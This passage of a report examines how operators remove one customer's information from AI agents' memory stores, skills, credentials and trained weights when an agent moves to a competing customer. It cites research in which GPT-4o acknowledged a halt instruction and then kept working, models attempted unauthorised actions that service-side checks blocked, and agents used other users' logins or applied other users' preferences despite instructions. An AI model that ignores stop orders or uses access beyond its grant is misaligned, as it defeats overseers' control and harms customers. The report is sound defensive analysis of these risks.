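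The formula predicted the losses well in Ameur and colleagues' tests, which did delete records at random. The whole-session memories drew on an average of 181.5 turns each, partly because the model also read older summaries. Deleting 1% of turns removed 73.0% of these memories, and the formula had predicted 77.2%. The four-turn memories drew on an average of 3.8 turns each, and the same deletion removed 3.8% of them, as predicted.

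Small windows did not make the memory less useful. The researchers used only questions whose evidence had survived, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matched the correct answer.

| Memories written from | Before deletion | After deleting 1% of turns | After rewriting the affected memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Four turns | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

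Rewriting restored both kinds of memory and took 19 minutes for the whole-session memories. Small windows may suit these conversations better than accounting work, where the reason for a payment can be spread over weeks of messages.

Default settings can also mix records without an operator noticing. By default, mem0 gives its model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory. When Ameur and colleagues added Linera to mem0 and deleted the messages containing secrets from a run of 60 messages, only 3 of 130 memories remained.

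Operators should separate customers' records before the agent writes anything. In the invented case, separate stores and sessions would prevent any memory from being derived from both Alder's and Birch's records. Ameur and colleagues recommend a separate master secret for each user of a shared service. If each customer had its own secret, the operator could destroy Alder's when the contract ends, making all of Alder's stored memory unreadable without losing any of Birch's.

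Skills need particular care because they are meant to be reused elsewhere. If the agent writes a general skill after reading Alder's records, the skill belongs in Alder's store, even if it doesn't mention Alder. An operator that wants skills it can use for all its customers can have the agent write them in a session that contains only the operator's own guidance.

### Material trained into the model's weights

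None of these methods works on a model trained on the records, because the trained model no longer uses them. If the hypothetical operator had trained a model on Alder's past invoices, deleting every invoice would not change the model's behavior.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a language model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights trained for a particular purpose and stored separately from the original model. Part of the adapter's training material had become invalid. They compared repairing the memory store, unlearning, and doing both. Unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material.

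| Treatment | Invalid material suppressed in the model | Actions that still used invalid information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 100% |
| Repairing the memory store only | 12.5% | 0% |
| Unlearning only | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| Both | 86.4% | 0% |

Repairing the store barely changed the model, and unlearning left old summaries and other stored items in use. An operator with old material in both the store and the model has to deal with both.

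The standard of comparison is a model retrained without the deleted material. Retraining achieved 91.8% suppression. The unlearning method came fairly close in less than an eighth of the computing time, and it kept 93.4% of the model's usefulness on other tasks, compared with 96.2% for retraining.

As with stored notes, good answers to test questions don't prove that the material is gone, because another question might bring it out. Ohrimenko notes that researchers have extracted supposedly forgotten data from models after approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights without retraining. Ding and colleagues describe work by Spohn and colleagues (2025) in which rephrased prompts recovered a concept that a model was supposed to have unlearned.

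Proving to a customer that unlearning has worked is harder still. According to Ding and colleagues' survey, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the result of unlearning depends on the order of a model's training stages. An operator that bought its model from someone else may not know that order. Sommer and colleagues (2020) proposed a statistical test that uses planted patterns to check whether a model still contains deleted data. But Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that a dishonest provider can keep using the data and still pass verification. Alder would therefore have to trust the operator to some extent even if the tests went well.

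Discarding the trained model avoids most of this uncertainty. If the operator trained a separate adapter on Alder's records alone, it can delete the adapter and return to the original model, whose weights never changed. It would also need to delete backups of the adapter and any version of the model that had the adapter merged into it. This would not affect Birch, whose work never depended on Alder's adapter.

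That option exists only if the operator kept customers' records separate during training. If it trained one adapter on both Alder's and Birch's records, it has to retrain on Birch's alone or rely on unlearning. If the operator used answers from Alder's model to train another model, the second model also derives from Alder's records, and deleting the first does not change the second.

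## How agents differ from staff who change jobs

A bookkeeper who changes jobs keeps what she knows, and nobody can delete it. Her old employer therefore closes her accounts and relies on legal duties to limit how she uses that knowledge. Many companies want to treat departing agents the same way, and part of this approach works well for agents.

### When people leave or move

The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* reproduces its personnel controls for companies that sell cloud services to the US government.

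| Control | When it applies | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| PS-4, termination | Someone leaves | Disable access within a set time, revoke credentials, hold an exit interview, recover security-related property, and keep its own access to the systems the person controlled |
| PS-5, transfer | Someone moves to another position inside the organisation | Check which access the person still needs, change it to match, and notify the responsible staff |
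| PS-7, external personnel | A supplier's employee with credentials or system access leaves or moves | Require the supplier to report the change within a set time |

PS-7 fits the invented accounts agent best because the agent belongs to the operator, so from Alder's side it resembles a supplier's employee. If Alder's contract applied PS-7's rule to agents, the operator would have to tell Alder when it reassigned one.

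None of these controls makes leavers forget what they know. An optional addition to PS-4 has the organisation tell them about their binding duties to protect its information and ask them to sign an acknowledgement. Older NIST guidance, reproduced in Tenable's *Personnel Termination*, suggests reminding people of nondisclosure agreements in the exit interview. It also notes that someone who stops coming to work may never have an interview.

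Some nondisclosure agreements between companies contain a *residuals clause*. It lets the receiving company's staff keep using general ideas they remember without looking at any document, usually described as information kept in "unaided memory". The clause typically excludes anything a person memorised in order to reuse it. Companies accept such clauses because an engineer who has seen a partner's plans can't work afterwards as if she hadn't seen them.

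Firms that advise competing clients need stricter controls, so they assign each client's work to a separate team and forbid the teams to share it.

### Brewer and Nash's wall

In 1989, Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned that practice into rules a computer could apply. They had in mind a market analyst who advises companies. Each company's files form a dataset, and competing companies form a conflict class. The analyst may open a new file only if, for every file she has already opened,

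*both files belong to the same company **or** their companies are in different conflict classes*

A new analyst may open any file. Once she has read Oil Company A's files, she may still read Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's. If she had read Oil Company B's files first, she would be barred from Oil Company A's instead.

The computer has to record who has read what, because the rule depends on whether an analyst "has, or has had" access. Cancelling her access to Oil Company A on Friday therefore doesn't allow her to read Oil Company B's files on Monday. Brewer and Nash give the example of a manager who wants one analyst to cover for a sick colleague. The manager can't tell from a list of current permissions whether that is safe, since the analyst may have read a competitor's files last year.

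The rule also means that a firm with five competing motor companies as clients needs at least five analysts. The firm may relax the rule for *sanitized* information, which is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from.

Brewer and Nash's second rule lets an analyst write to a company's files only if she can't read any other company's unsanitized files. Without it, she could copy Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's file, where a colleague who works for Bank A and Oil Company B would find them. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues point out in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) that the rule revokes permissions without anyone asking. An analyst who has worked on Oil Company A's files and then reads Bank A's can no longer write to either.

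Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, called that result unacceptable, because a consultant with two clients could not record any work. He blamed a confusion between people and programs. In his version, the consultant may work for a bank and an oil company, but each program she runs can reach only one client's files. She herself still may not read the files of two competitors. Sandhu also accepted that no computer can stop a dishonest consultant from telephoning a newspaper, so firms have to trust the people they employ.

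### The case for treating agents as employees

At the CES trade show in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang described agents as a digital workforce that companies would onboard "just like you onboard an employee" (Dern, 2025, *AI Agents*). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) extends the idea to departures. Many companies use the SCIM standard to pass changes from the personnel system to every connected application, so an employee's accounts close when they resign. A draft extension would give each agent a SCIM record too. When an agent leaves, the company would delete its record as well as revoke its credentials, and every connected system would then remove the agent's permissions.

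Treating an agent like a departing employee is attractive because companies already own the software and know how to use it. This works if the agent, as is usually true of an employee, departs once, has one identity record, shares its access with no one, and can owe a duty of confidentiality. NHIMG, a trade group for machine identities, argues in its guide *What breaks when an AI agent is offboarded like a human employee?* that the ordinary leaver process misses credentials because agents hold keys and permissions in applications that the central directory doesn't cover. A company could close that gap by connecting more applications to the directory, but the other difficulties come from the way agents work.

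### Departures that happen more than once

When an employee resigns, the personnel department records a date. There is no such signal for an agent, so according to NHIMG's *AI agent leaver workflows expose the NHI offboarding gap*, someone has to infer its departure from a closed project, a change of vendor or a long period of inactivity.

Even when the date of a move is known, an agent may not stop all its old work on that date. Suppose the operator runs two copies of the accounts agent. On Monday one starts work for Birch while the other finishes Alder's month-end accounts. Marking "the agent" as departed would stop work that Alder wants, and marking it as active would leave the copy working for Birch with access it shouldn't have. NHIMG reports that no universal standard covers such cases, but that practice is moving towards more states than on and off. One is "drained", which in engineering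 usually means that a program finishes its current work and accepts no more.

Restored snapshots are harder to fit into a leaver process because employees can't be restored to an earlier state. Operators save an agent's complete state to recover from faults. If the operator restores Friday's snapshot in December, the agent will have Alder's notes in its memory and Alder's ledger key in its settings. The key will fail if Alder revoked it at the ledger service, but the agent can use the notes immediately. The operator therefore needs software that checks, every time an agent starts, which customers it may serve and which stores it may open.

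An agent can also remain after its creator leaves. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends transferring ownership automatically and not tying an agent's management to one user's account. The new owner then has to do the kind of review that PS-5 requires for a transferred employee.

### Copies, sub-agents and identity records

Sandhu's model gives each person exactly one identity in the system. A company can arrange this for staff through careful administration, but it is much harder for agents. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that anyone who has a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can enforce one identity per copy without tying it to particular hardware. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions also has nothing persistent to which a lasting identity could be attached.

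Even the number of agents can be unclear. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, and these consult models from other companies. Three months later, investigators arrive because something in the group used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection. The 18 original instances could count as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory.

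Arbel and colleagues need a way to tell whether two copies are the same agent because they want the law to penalise the right one. Alder can revoke access without deciding this, as long as it can find every credential that opens its systems and the operator can find every store that holds Alder's information. Inventories of credentials and stores are therefore a better basis for ending access than a list of agents.

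The inventories will be incomplete if agents create other agents unobserved. A departing employee may have shared her password with a colleague, but she can't have left behind a copy of herself that still does her job. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes sub-agents, which often end with their task, from copies that persist and take part in their own workflows. Under current arrangements, an agent can create either kind without anyone registering it or recording the authority it acts under.

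Copied agents also repeat mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that one flaw in a specification can appear in every agent built from it, whereas independent employees make varied errors. If the hypothetical operator runs 300 agents from one template, and the template's clean-up script overlooks the folder for working files, all 300 will leave their files behind. Among 300 bookkeepers, some would clear their desks without being told. However, the operator can correct the script once for all 300 agents, whereas no training course corrects every employee at once.

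### Who can owe a duty

PS-4's acknowledgement works, when it does, because the person who signs it can be sued or lose her reputation or her next job. An agent can write "I will keep this confidential", but it has no legal identity and nothing to lose, so its promise is poor evidence of what it will do. In the halt-notice tests described earlier, GPT-4o acknowledged an instruction to stop and then carried on.

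The same difficulty arises under European data protection law. Article 28(3)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to ensure that the *persons* authorised to process it have committed themselves to confidentiality. An agent can't make that commitment, so the operator and the staff who run the agent have to make it instead.

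People also apply some judgement. If a manager at Birch asks the newly hired bookkeeper what Alder pays for packaging, she will probably recognise the problem and refuse. Some of the agents in Okta's tests also refused to reveal secrets, so O'Reilly's *Posthuman*, a commentary on managing agents, is too sweeping when it argues that an agent doesn't push back as a colleague might unless someone has told it to. But an agent's refusal depends on the model and the wording of the request, so it is much weaker protection than keeping Alder's price out of the prompt.

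Arbel and colleagues think the law could eventually give agents direct incentives. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. An agent that needed those resources for its goals would have a reason to avoid damages, even if obeying the law was not one of those goals. This is still a proposal, and it depends on agents responding consistently to incentives. Alder would also still have a claim against a company whose workers change, as it would with an ordinary company.

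The employee analogy is most useful for controls that don't require the agent to do anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists limited permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and supplier checks among the practices that companies can extend to agents. PS-5's central question, whether there is still an operational need for each permission, makes as much sense for an agent as for an employee.

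### The case that agents are easier

The opposite argument is that removing what people know is harder than removing what agents know. An operator can read an agent's notes, delete them and start a new instance with no information about Alder, whereas nobody can search a bookkeeper's memory for what she learned there, and no court can order her to forget it. On this view, companies should stop copying procedures designed for people, because agents make much better ones possible.

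A fresh instance of a model has only its weights and its prompt, so if neither contains Alder's information, the agent has none to disclose. An operator that kept Alder's records, notes and sessions separate from the start could cut an agent off from them more completely than anyone could cut off a human employee.

Operators who didn't will find it harder, because information survives in summaries and skills after its source is deleted, as the deletion experiments showed. If several agents wrote to the same memory, resetting the accounts agent leaves Alder's notes available to all the others, and a new instance will read them as soon as the software connects it to that memory. Clearing the stores also doesn't change a model trained on Alder's invoices.

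Operators also have a commercial reason not to erase everything. A bookkeeper with ten years' experience is worth more than a beginner, and Birch may be choosing this operator because its agent has handled hundreds of awkward suppliers. Each full reset discards some of that experience. The operator will want to keep it, and the operator decides what counts as erased.

The know-how may not have been the operator's in the first place. *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observes that companies may build agents that capture elements of their professionals' reasoning inside the institution. By contrast, a junior lawyer who learns from a partner keeps those lessons when she changes jobs. Suppose Alder's bookkeeper spends a year correcting the operator's agent, which saves each correction. Those corrections, which record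 her judgement, stay in the operator's files when she leaves Alder, and they may remain there, available to Birch, even after Alder leaves the operator.

The operator might preserve some of the notes' value by removing names and amounts and keeping a general rule about late payments. Brewer and Nash warned that sanitizing information this way works only when there is enough data to stop people from working out the source. An average drawn from 200 customers may be safe, but if the operator has served only two packaging buyers, Birch will know whose experience it is reading.

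### Has a reset agent read Alder's files?

Suppose Alder and Birch are competitors, so the wall applies. The operator erases the accounts agent's memory on Friday and starts it working for Birch on Monday under the same name. Under Brewer and Nash's rule, anyone who has read Alder's files may never read Birch's, and the rule has no way to reset the history of past access.

Taken literally, their rule doesn't apply to the agent, because they define a user as a human being and treat programs as acting for one. They also reject counting a person and a program together as one user, because an analyst could then read two competitors' files by switching programs. But the rule does still apply to the people who supervise the agent. If an account manager at the operator supervised the agent's work for Alder and read its reports, she still knows what she read after the operator starts a fresh agent,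 so she shouldn't supervise the work for Birch either.

Their definition makes the wall follow the person because a person who switches programs takes her memory with her. An agent's memory goes only where the software attaches it, so when an agent switches customers, the wall should follow the stored information and anything made from it, regardless of the agent's name.

| What the operator starts for Birch | Has it "read" Alder's files? |
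|---|---|
| The same agent, with new sessions and empty stores | No |
| A new agent with a new name and Alder's notes | Yes |
| A new agent with a general skill written from Alder's records | Yes, as far as the skill goes |
| Friday's snapshot of the old agent | Yes |
| An agent with empty stores and a model trained on Alder's invoices | Yes, to an unknown extent |

Capozucca and colleagues provide some support for the first row. In one interpretation of the model, people who have not yet read any company's files may write to any of them, because they can contribute only their own prior knowledge, none of which came from a client. The same is true of a fresh instance, as long as its initial weights and skills contain none of Alder's information.

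Sandhu's distinction between people and programs also suits this arrangement. Each running instance works for one company, while the operator may serve competing companies. This makes the wall much easier to set up than it is for a firm of analysts. Five competing customers still need five separate readers. The operator can start five instances, each with its own store, in minutes, but finding five supervisors will be harder.

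### Residuals clauses and exact records

A residuals clause in its contract with Alder gives an operator only a weak argument that the agent may keep stored notes as things it remembers. Such a clause makes allowance for human memory, which is incomplete, fades and can't be emptied. An agent's notes can reproduce a price to the penny after three years, and the operator can copy them to a thousand other agents or delete them. They are much more like the bookkeeper's notebook than her memory, and no employer would let her take the notebook to Birch.

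The usual exclusion supports the same conclusion. If a clause doesn't cover facts that someone memorised in order to reuse them, it is hard to see how it could cover facts in a memory system, whose only purpose is to save them for reuse.

Model weights are closer to unaided memory, since a trained model can answer without looking anything up. An operator could argue in good faith that a model trained on Alder's invoices has gained general skill in reading invoices, as a bookkeeper would. But the training may also have stored particular invoices, which would give every customer who uses the model access to them. It is hard to predict how a court would apply a clause written for people to such a case. The parties should settle the question in the contract, and Alder should ask for wording that limits any residuals clause to human beings.

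A total ban on keeping general lessons may be too strict. "Phone a supplier before paying late" is ordinary good practice, and nobody would accuse a bookkeeper of stealing it by using it in a new job. Nobody can inspect what a bookkeeper has learned, but an agent's skills are often written down, so the operator can show Alder the exact text of each skill it wants to keep, and Alder can approve some and refuse others.

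### Agents as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies should manage AI models as they manage powerful staff. Nadella notes that engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to particular lines of code but can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. A company remains responsible for the results whatever assurances the model's maker gives.

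Nadella proposes treating every advanced model as an insider risk because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He doesn't claim that models are malicious. Companies have decades of practice managing insiders by establishing who each one is, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries. Nadella wants those controls to be outside the model, following a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions.

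Nadella also set out seven principles, according to Constantin's (2026) report for The Next Web, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. They include tamper-proof records of what models do and an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task. No model should be responsible for checking its own work.

The essay is about agents at work and doesn't discuss what happens when they leave, but some of its points also apply then. If a model shouldn't verify its own work, Alder shouldn't accept the departing agent's statement that it has deleted its notes. If the controls are outside the model, Alder can end the agent's access without its cooperation. The emergency brake only suspends the agent, so it can't replace revocation.

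Insider controls may work better on agents than on people. Sandhu had to trust his consultants because they could always pass on information by telephone. An agent can communicate only through the tools and network connections it is given, so a company that controls those can control all its communication. However, warnings about prosecution, which keep many human insiders honest, don't deter agents.

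Microsoft sells software for managing agents' identities, so Nadella's conclusion suits its business. His argument doesn't depend on that interest, though. The experiments on mid-task revocation support its main point, because checks at the service stopped unauthorised actions that the models attempted.

### Agents as software with a human owner

Another school rejects the comparison with staff because, in its view, an agent has no authority of its own and only exercises someone else's. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply this view to online accounts. They argue that a user who may search, book or pay manually can authorise a program to do so for her. She can revoke that authority, it can't exceed her own, and she remains the account holder.

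This makes the end of a job simple in principle. The hypothetical agent read Alder's mailbox because a bookkeeper at Alder let it use her access. Once she withdraws that permission, the agent has no mailbox access to take to Birch. Delegation also settles who is responsible for mistakes. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable through the operator, the agent and any sub-agent to the human who delegated it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for an identifiable party to be accountable for each agent, as managers are for their teams.

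Zhang and Xu use an economic model to compare rules under which the platform decides, the user decides, or an agent gains protected access by meeting conditions such as revocability and auditability. Because unrestricted delegation leaves some of the risk with the platform and third parties, they prefer the conditional rule in many settings and don't conclude that users should be free to automate everything. Their simulations illustrate this reasoning and aren't estimates for any real dispute.

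Even when an agent has an owner, the owner may not know what it is doing. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a person can't adequately supervise even one agent working at machine speed, yet has to answer for every agent it creates. Arbel and colleagues add that agents make countless decisions that no human considers or reviews, so holding humans liable won't prevent every harm. Recording the owner's name helps Alder's lawyers after a leak but doesn't keep Alder's prices out of Birch's reports.

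A company can treat an agent as both an insider and software with an owner. "Insider" describes how much damage the agent could do and how tightly to contain it, while "software with an owner" describes who gives it authority and who pays when it goes wrong. Microsoft combines the two positions. Mijares Torres (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* (Bloomberg) that the company's September 2026 guidelines state that AI models should not have rights or legal personhood. When an agent moves to a new customer, legal duties should follow ownership, and the operator should design the system on the assumption that the agent is an insider.

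### The provider's duty to return or delete data

The GDPR puts the main duty on the service provider. Under Article 28(3)(g), if the provider processes personal data for a customer, their contract must require the provider to delete or return all of that data, as the customer chooses, when the service ends. The provider must also delete existing copies unless EU or national law requires it to keep them.

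If the law applies to the invented case, the operator owes this duty to Alder however many agents, copies and sub-agents did the work, so nobody has to decide which of them "left". Article 28(4) requires a subcontractor that handles the data to accept the same obligations, so they still apply when a sub-agent runs on another company's machines. Article 28(3)(h) also requires the operator to allow audits and give Alder the information it needs to verify compliance, which is more than most employers can demand of a former bookkeeper.

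The duty covers the agent's own writing as well as the files Alder supplied. Article 28(3)(g) refers to all the personal data and makes no exception for a profile entry the agent wrote about the finance director. It is less certain whether the duty covers trained models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators should assess each case. An operator therefore can't assume that its obligation excludes the model's weights.

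Much of what Alder wants to protect, however, is not personal data. Article 28 doesn't protect the price per tonne in a contract between two companies, for example, because the price isn't information about an identifiable person. The deletion duty also starts only when the service ends, so moving the agent from purchasing to payroll at Alder doesn't trigger it, although other GDPR rules still limit how the operator uses personal data. Alder needs a contract that covers business secrets, includes derived notes and trained models in what the operator must delete, and makes a change of role a trigger for deletion.

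If the operator keeps Alder's personal data to make its agent better at serving Birch, the operator is now deciding what the data is for. Article 28(10) of the GDPR then treats the operator as a controller, the party with primary responsibility under the regulation, and it would need its own lawful basis for using the data.

Professional bodies have begun to apply their existing confidentiality rules to AI. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association warned that a tool that learns from what lawyers enter could reveal one client's information to lawyers in the same firm whom an ethical wall should keep from seeing it. The association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering that client's information into such a tool, and considered general wording in an engagement letter insufficient.

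The opinion is advice to American lawyers, but accountants face the same danger. A firm can put Alder's and Birch's teams on separate floors and forbid them to speak to each other. If both teams use an agent with a shared memory, Birch's team can still learn Alder's prices by asking an ordinary question, without either team breaking a rule.

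## Carrying out a change of customer and checking it

An operator can move its agent to a new customer by starting a fresh instance, giving one agent a separate memory and document index for each customer, or keeping the existing agent and removing the old customer's material.

### Three designs for the move

| Design | What Alder must trust | Experience lost | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
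| Fresh instance with empty stores | The model's weights, and the settings and skills the instance starts with | Everything learned at Alder, except skills that somebody approves | A shared folder or skill library reconnects the instance to old material |
| One agent with separate stores | Every program that reads or writes records, and the record of which customer the agent is serving | None while Alder's store exists, but Birch gets no benefit from it | One search path or background job ignores the boundary |
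| Same agent with selected material removed | The lineage record and the judgement of whoever selects the material | Least, if the selection is accurate | A summary or skill derived from Alder's records survives |

A fresh instance is the easiest to check, because the operator can list the few things it starts with, but it lacks the experience that earlier work provided. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared experience helps, using seven combinations of model and agent software and five made-up users. Agents without memory passed 72% of the final round's tasks, and agents with a memory that drew on every user's work passed 86–90%. Most of those tasks had come up in an earlier round. In a second experiment, the gain was about 10 percentage points on tasks that no agent had attempted before.

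Even a fresh instance shares a model, and often a server, with other customers. Arceo and Narsing accept a shared model if the software isolates each customer's prompts, but this isolation does not remove information already in the weights. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers recovered large portions of other users' queries from servers that reuse computation between requests with the same opening text. An operator can turn off this reuse between customers.

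Separate stores suit an operator that expects Alder to return, or whose agent serves several customers at once. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that the separation must cover retrieval, consolidation, publication, deletion and audit as well as storage. Published faults support this. In one product, the program that extracted facts from notes saved them without an owner, which let every agent read them. According to *Entity-Collision* (2026), the developers fixed the fault with one line of code before it reached any outside user.

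*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a filter between groups of agents within one account. About 44% of searches aimed at another group's record still found it. An agent that knew a record's identifier could also fetch that record directly. The service blocked direct fetches in May 2026, and all 36 repeat attempts failed.

The stores may also share physical storage. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), mem0 keeps everyone's memories together and separates them with filters on their labels. Alder would have to trust fewer programs if each customer had a separate database and encryption key.

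Selective removal keeps the most experience but needs the most evidence, because a few missing lineage links can leave many derived items in use. It is reasonable when an agent moves from purchasing to payroll within Alder, where a missed note does limited harm. For the invented move to Birch, it is much safer to keep separate stores from the first day and start a fresh instance on Monday.

### What may carry over

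An operator may still want the new instance to keep some of what the old one learned. Some research systems share such lessons widely. *SkillClaw* (2026) collects sessions from many users' agents, turns them into one skill library and sends it back to every agent.

Wang and colleagues' system is more selective. A lesson can go to one user's work with one agent, to all of one user's agents, to every user of one agent, or to everybody. The rule for choosing amounts to this:

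*a customer may receive a lesson only if it is valid for that customer **and** reveals nothing private about anyone else*

To apply the second condition, the software splits each session into reusable and protected material and gives each part to a separate writer. The writer that receives protected material can't write shared lessons. The researchers planted private facts in the agents' workspaces and later searched the shared memory for them. Three versions of the system leaked nothing in about 18,000 searches each, and the fourth leaked four times.

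These results may not extend to companies, because Wang and colleagues assume that every private fact belongs to one person. They acknowledge that their rule can't express a secret that a team owns, and Alder's supply prices are such a secret.

Another approach is to share procedures without the user-specific values. In Hu, Zhao and colleagues' *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), a shared lesson might tell an agent to check the user's preferred naming style, which the agent looks up in the current user's memory. On a web-navigation benchmark, sharing procedures raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4–4.1 percentage points over using only the user's own experience. The benefit disappeared when users already had experience of nearly every website. An agent that has served Birch's industry for years may therefore gain little from Alder's lessons.

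Three invented cases show how an operator could apply the rule.

The first is a general spreadsheet method: sort payments and invoices by amount, match them, and list any left over. It is valid for Birch and reveals nothing about Alder, so it may carry over once somebody has reviewed it. The reviewer should look for local habits as well as secrets. In Yang, Li and colleagues' *No Attacker Needed* (2026), one user told an agent that "last year" meant the past 12 months, and the agent then gave another user a wrong count. Across three datasets, harmless conventions like this changed 57–71% of later results. The researchers chose later tasks related to each convention and used GPT-4o, an old model, so everyday rates are probably lower.

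Rewriting the stored text to remove such conventions reduced the rate from 57% to 6% when the agents shared conversations. On a set of medical records, where the shared memory also contained program code, the rate fell only from 71% to 33%. If the invented method includes a formula, the operator should therefore test the formula against Birch's definitions of a financial year and a rounded total.

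The second case is a template that the agent built from Alder's invoices. Besides ordinary columns for date, supplier and tax, it may have a column for Alder's volume discount, a formula containing the price per tonne, and a hidden sheet of sample invoices. Blanking the values removes the price but leaves the discount column, so Birch can see that Alder has a volume discount. The template should stay with Alder unless Alder approves the exact file. Building a new one from Birch's invoices takes little work and avoids a dispute over reusing Alder's.

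An individual may object too. *Agentic Enterprise* (2025) notes that experts may not want an agent to share their know-how, even with colleagues, because their value depends on it. If Alder's bookkeeper designed the discount formula, Alder should ask her before approving the template.

The third case is knowledge of Alder's prices. It may be accurate and very useful to Birch, but it fails the second condition, so the new instance must not have it in any form, including advice derived from it, such as a recommendation to ask the packaging supplier for 8% less.

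Labelling the prices as Alder's and telling the agent not to use them isn't enough. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that showed agents other users' preferences, with the source marked and an instruction not to apply them. Some agents applied them anyway. Among the failed tasks in which agents had been shown these preferences, the researchers confirmed misuse in about 3.4%, and in 10.7% for one model on coding tasks. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't give an overall rate.

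### The four states of an agent's identity

During the move, the operator needs to record whether the agent may act and for whom. The four states from Surapani and colleagues work well if the operator applies them to an identity created for one customer rather than to the agent as a whole.

| State | What the identity may do | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet, though the operator has recorded its owner, tools and limits | The Birch identity over the weekend |
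| Active | Act within its grants | The Alder identity until Friday evening |
| Suspended | Nothing, though its permissions may still be on file | The Alder identity during the clean-up |
| Retired | Nothing, permanently | The Alder identity after the clean-up |

With a separate identity for each customer, nobody has to edit Alder's permissions to fit Birch. The Alder identity never becomes active again, and if Alder returns, the operator registers a new one.

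Retiring an identity keeps its name, owner and history. If the operator deleted it, the payment log would contain an identifier that nobody could explain, and a later agent might receive the same one. Retiring the identity also makes late activity visible. The Sprinto column in Help Net Security recommends recording when the operator disabled the identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after the identity was disabled, something is still running.

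Practitioners disagree about how much else to keep. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* quotes a services executive who would deactivate an agent, archive its prompts and knowledge, and stay ready to bring it back quickly. A security director in the same article would clean up almost as if the agent had never existed. Archiving the agent makes sense when its replacement might fail, but it is wrong for a departing customer because the archive contains everything the customer wants removed.

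### The order of the steps

Some preparation belongs in the week before. IT Brew reports a recommendation to study the agent's last 60 days of activity, which would reveal most of the systems and people that depend on it. For a job that runs once a quarter, the operator needs a longer period. Then, on the invented agent's last Friday, the work proceeds as follows:

1. The operator suspends the Alder identity and stops the agent and its sub-agent. This comes first because a working agent can queue a payment or write a note while people are still counting the old ones.
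2. Alder and the operator stop new grants and token renewals. Suspension doesn't prevent a colleague from approving another connection, and any grant made later would be missing from the next step's list.
3. The operator lists what the agent holds. It asks the token issuers, the broker, the scheduler and each store, because the agent's own account may be incomplete. Besides the six items in the example, the list should include rules that start the agent automatically and promises it has made to suppliers, two kinds of lasting state that Ding and colleagues distinguish from memory. The list has to come before any deletion, since a deleted grant may have been the only evidence of the sub-agent's key.
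4. Alder revokes the ledger keys and the mailbox grant at the services themselves. If this came after the next step, a forgotten program could add work to a queue that somebody had just cleared.
5. Alder's staff settle pending work, using their own logins. They decide whether Wednesday's payment should go ahead and obtain a verdict of finished, not finished or unknown on whatever remains.
6. The operator closes retrieval. It disconnects Alder's index, ends old sessions and discards saved answers. If the index stayed open, a background program could write a new summary of Alder's contracts just after the operator had cleared the memory.
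7. The operator treats the memory. It withdraws all of Alder's notes, working files and skills at once, then returns, deletes or archives each item as the contract and the law require. Only approved skills go into the new instance.
8. The operator checks the result and retires the Alder identity. It then activates the Birch identity with grants that Birch has issued.

An urgent item can go first. For example, if the payment were due at seven on Friday evening, Alder should withdraw its approval before doing anything else.

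The last two steps have to stay in this order because a leftover credential is most dangerous just after a move. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled the saved logins of 99 simulated users. The search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required, but agents rarely used it. However, when the current user's own login was missing from memory and somebody else's was presented as the user's record, seven models used the wrong account in 80–94% of runs. When the researchers added the right login, misuse almost disappeared in the two models they tested.

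An agent is in the same position if it starts work for Birch before it has Birch's credentials and still has Alder's in its notes. Revoking Alder's credentials in step 4 makes any forgotten copy useless, and clearing the notes in step 7 makes the agent less likely to try one. Naming the owner beside each login also helps. It reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one, but only when the name was correct.

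### Checking the result

The checks should be defined before anyone runs them. Otherwise, an operator that finds a record that counts against it may decide afterwards that the record was never part of the test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) calls for specifying the policy, the scope, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

| Check | Evidence of success | Result to record as "unknown" |
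|---|---|---|
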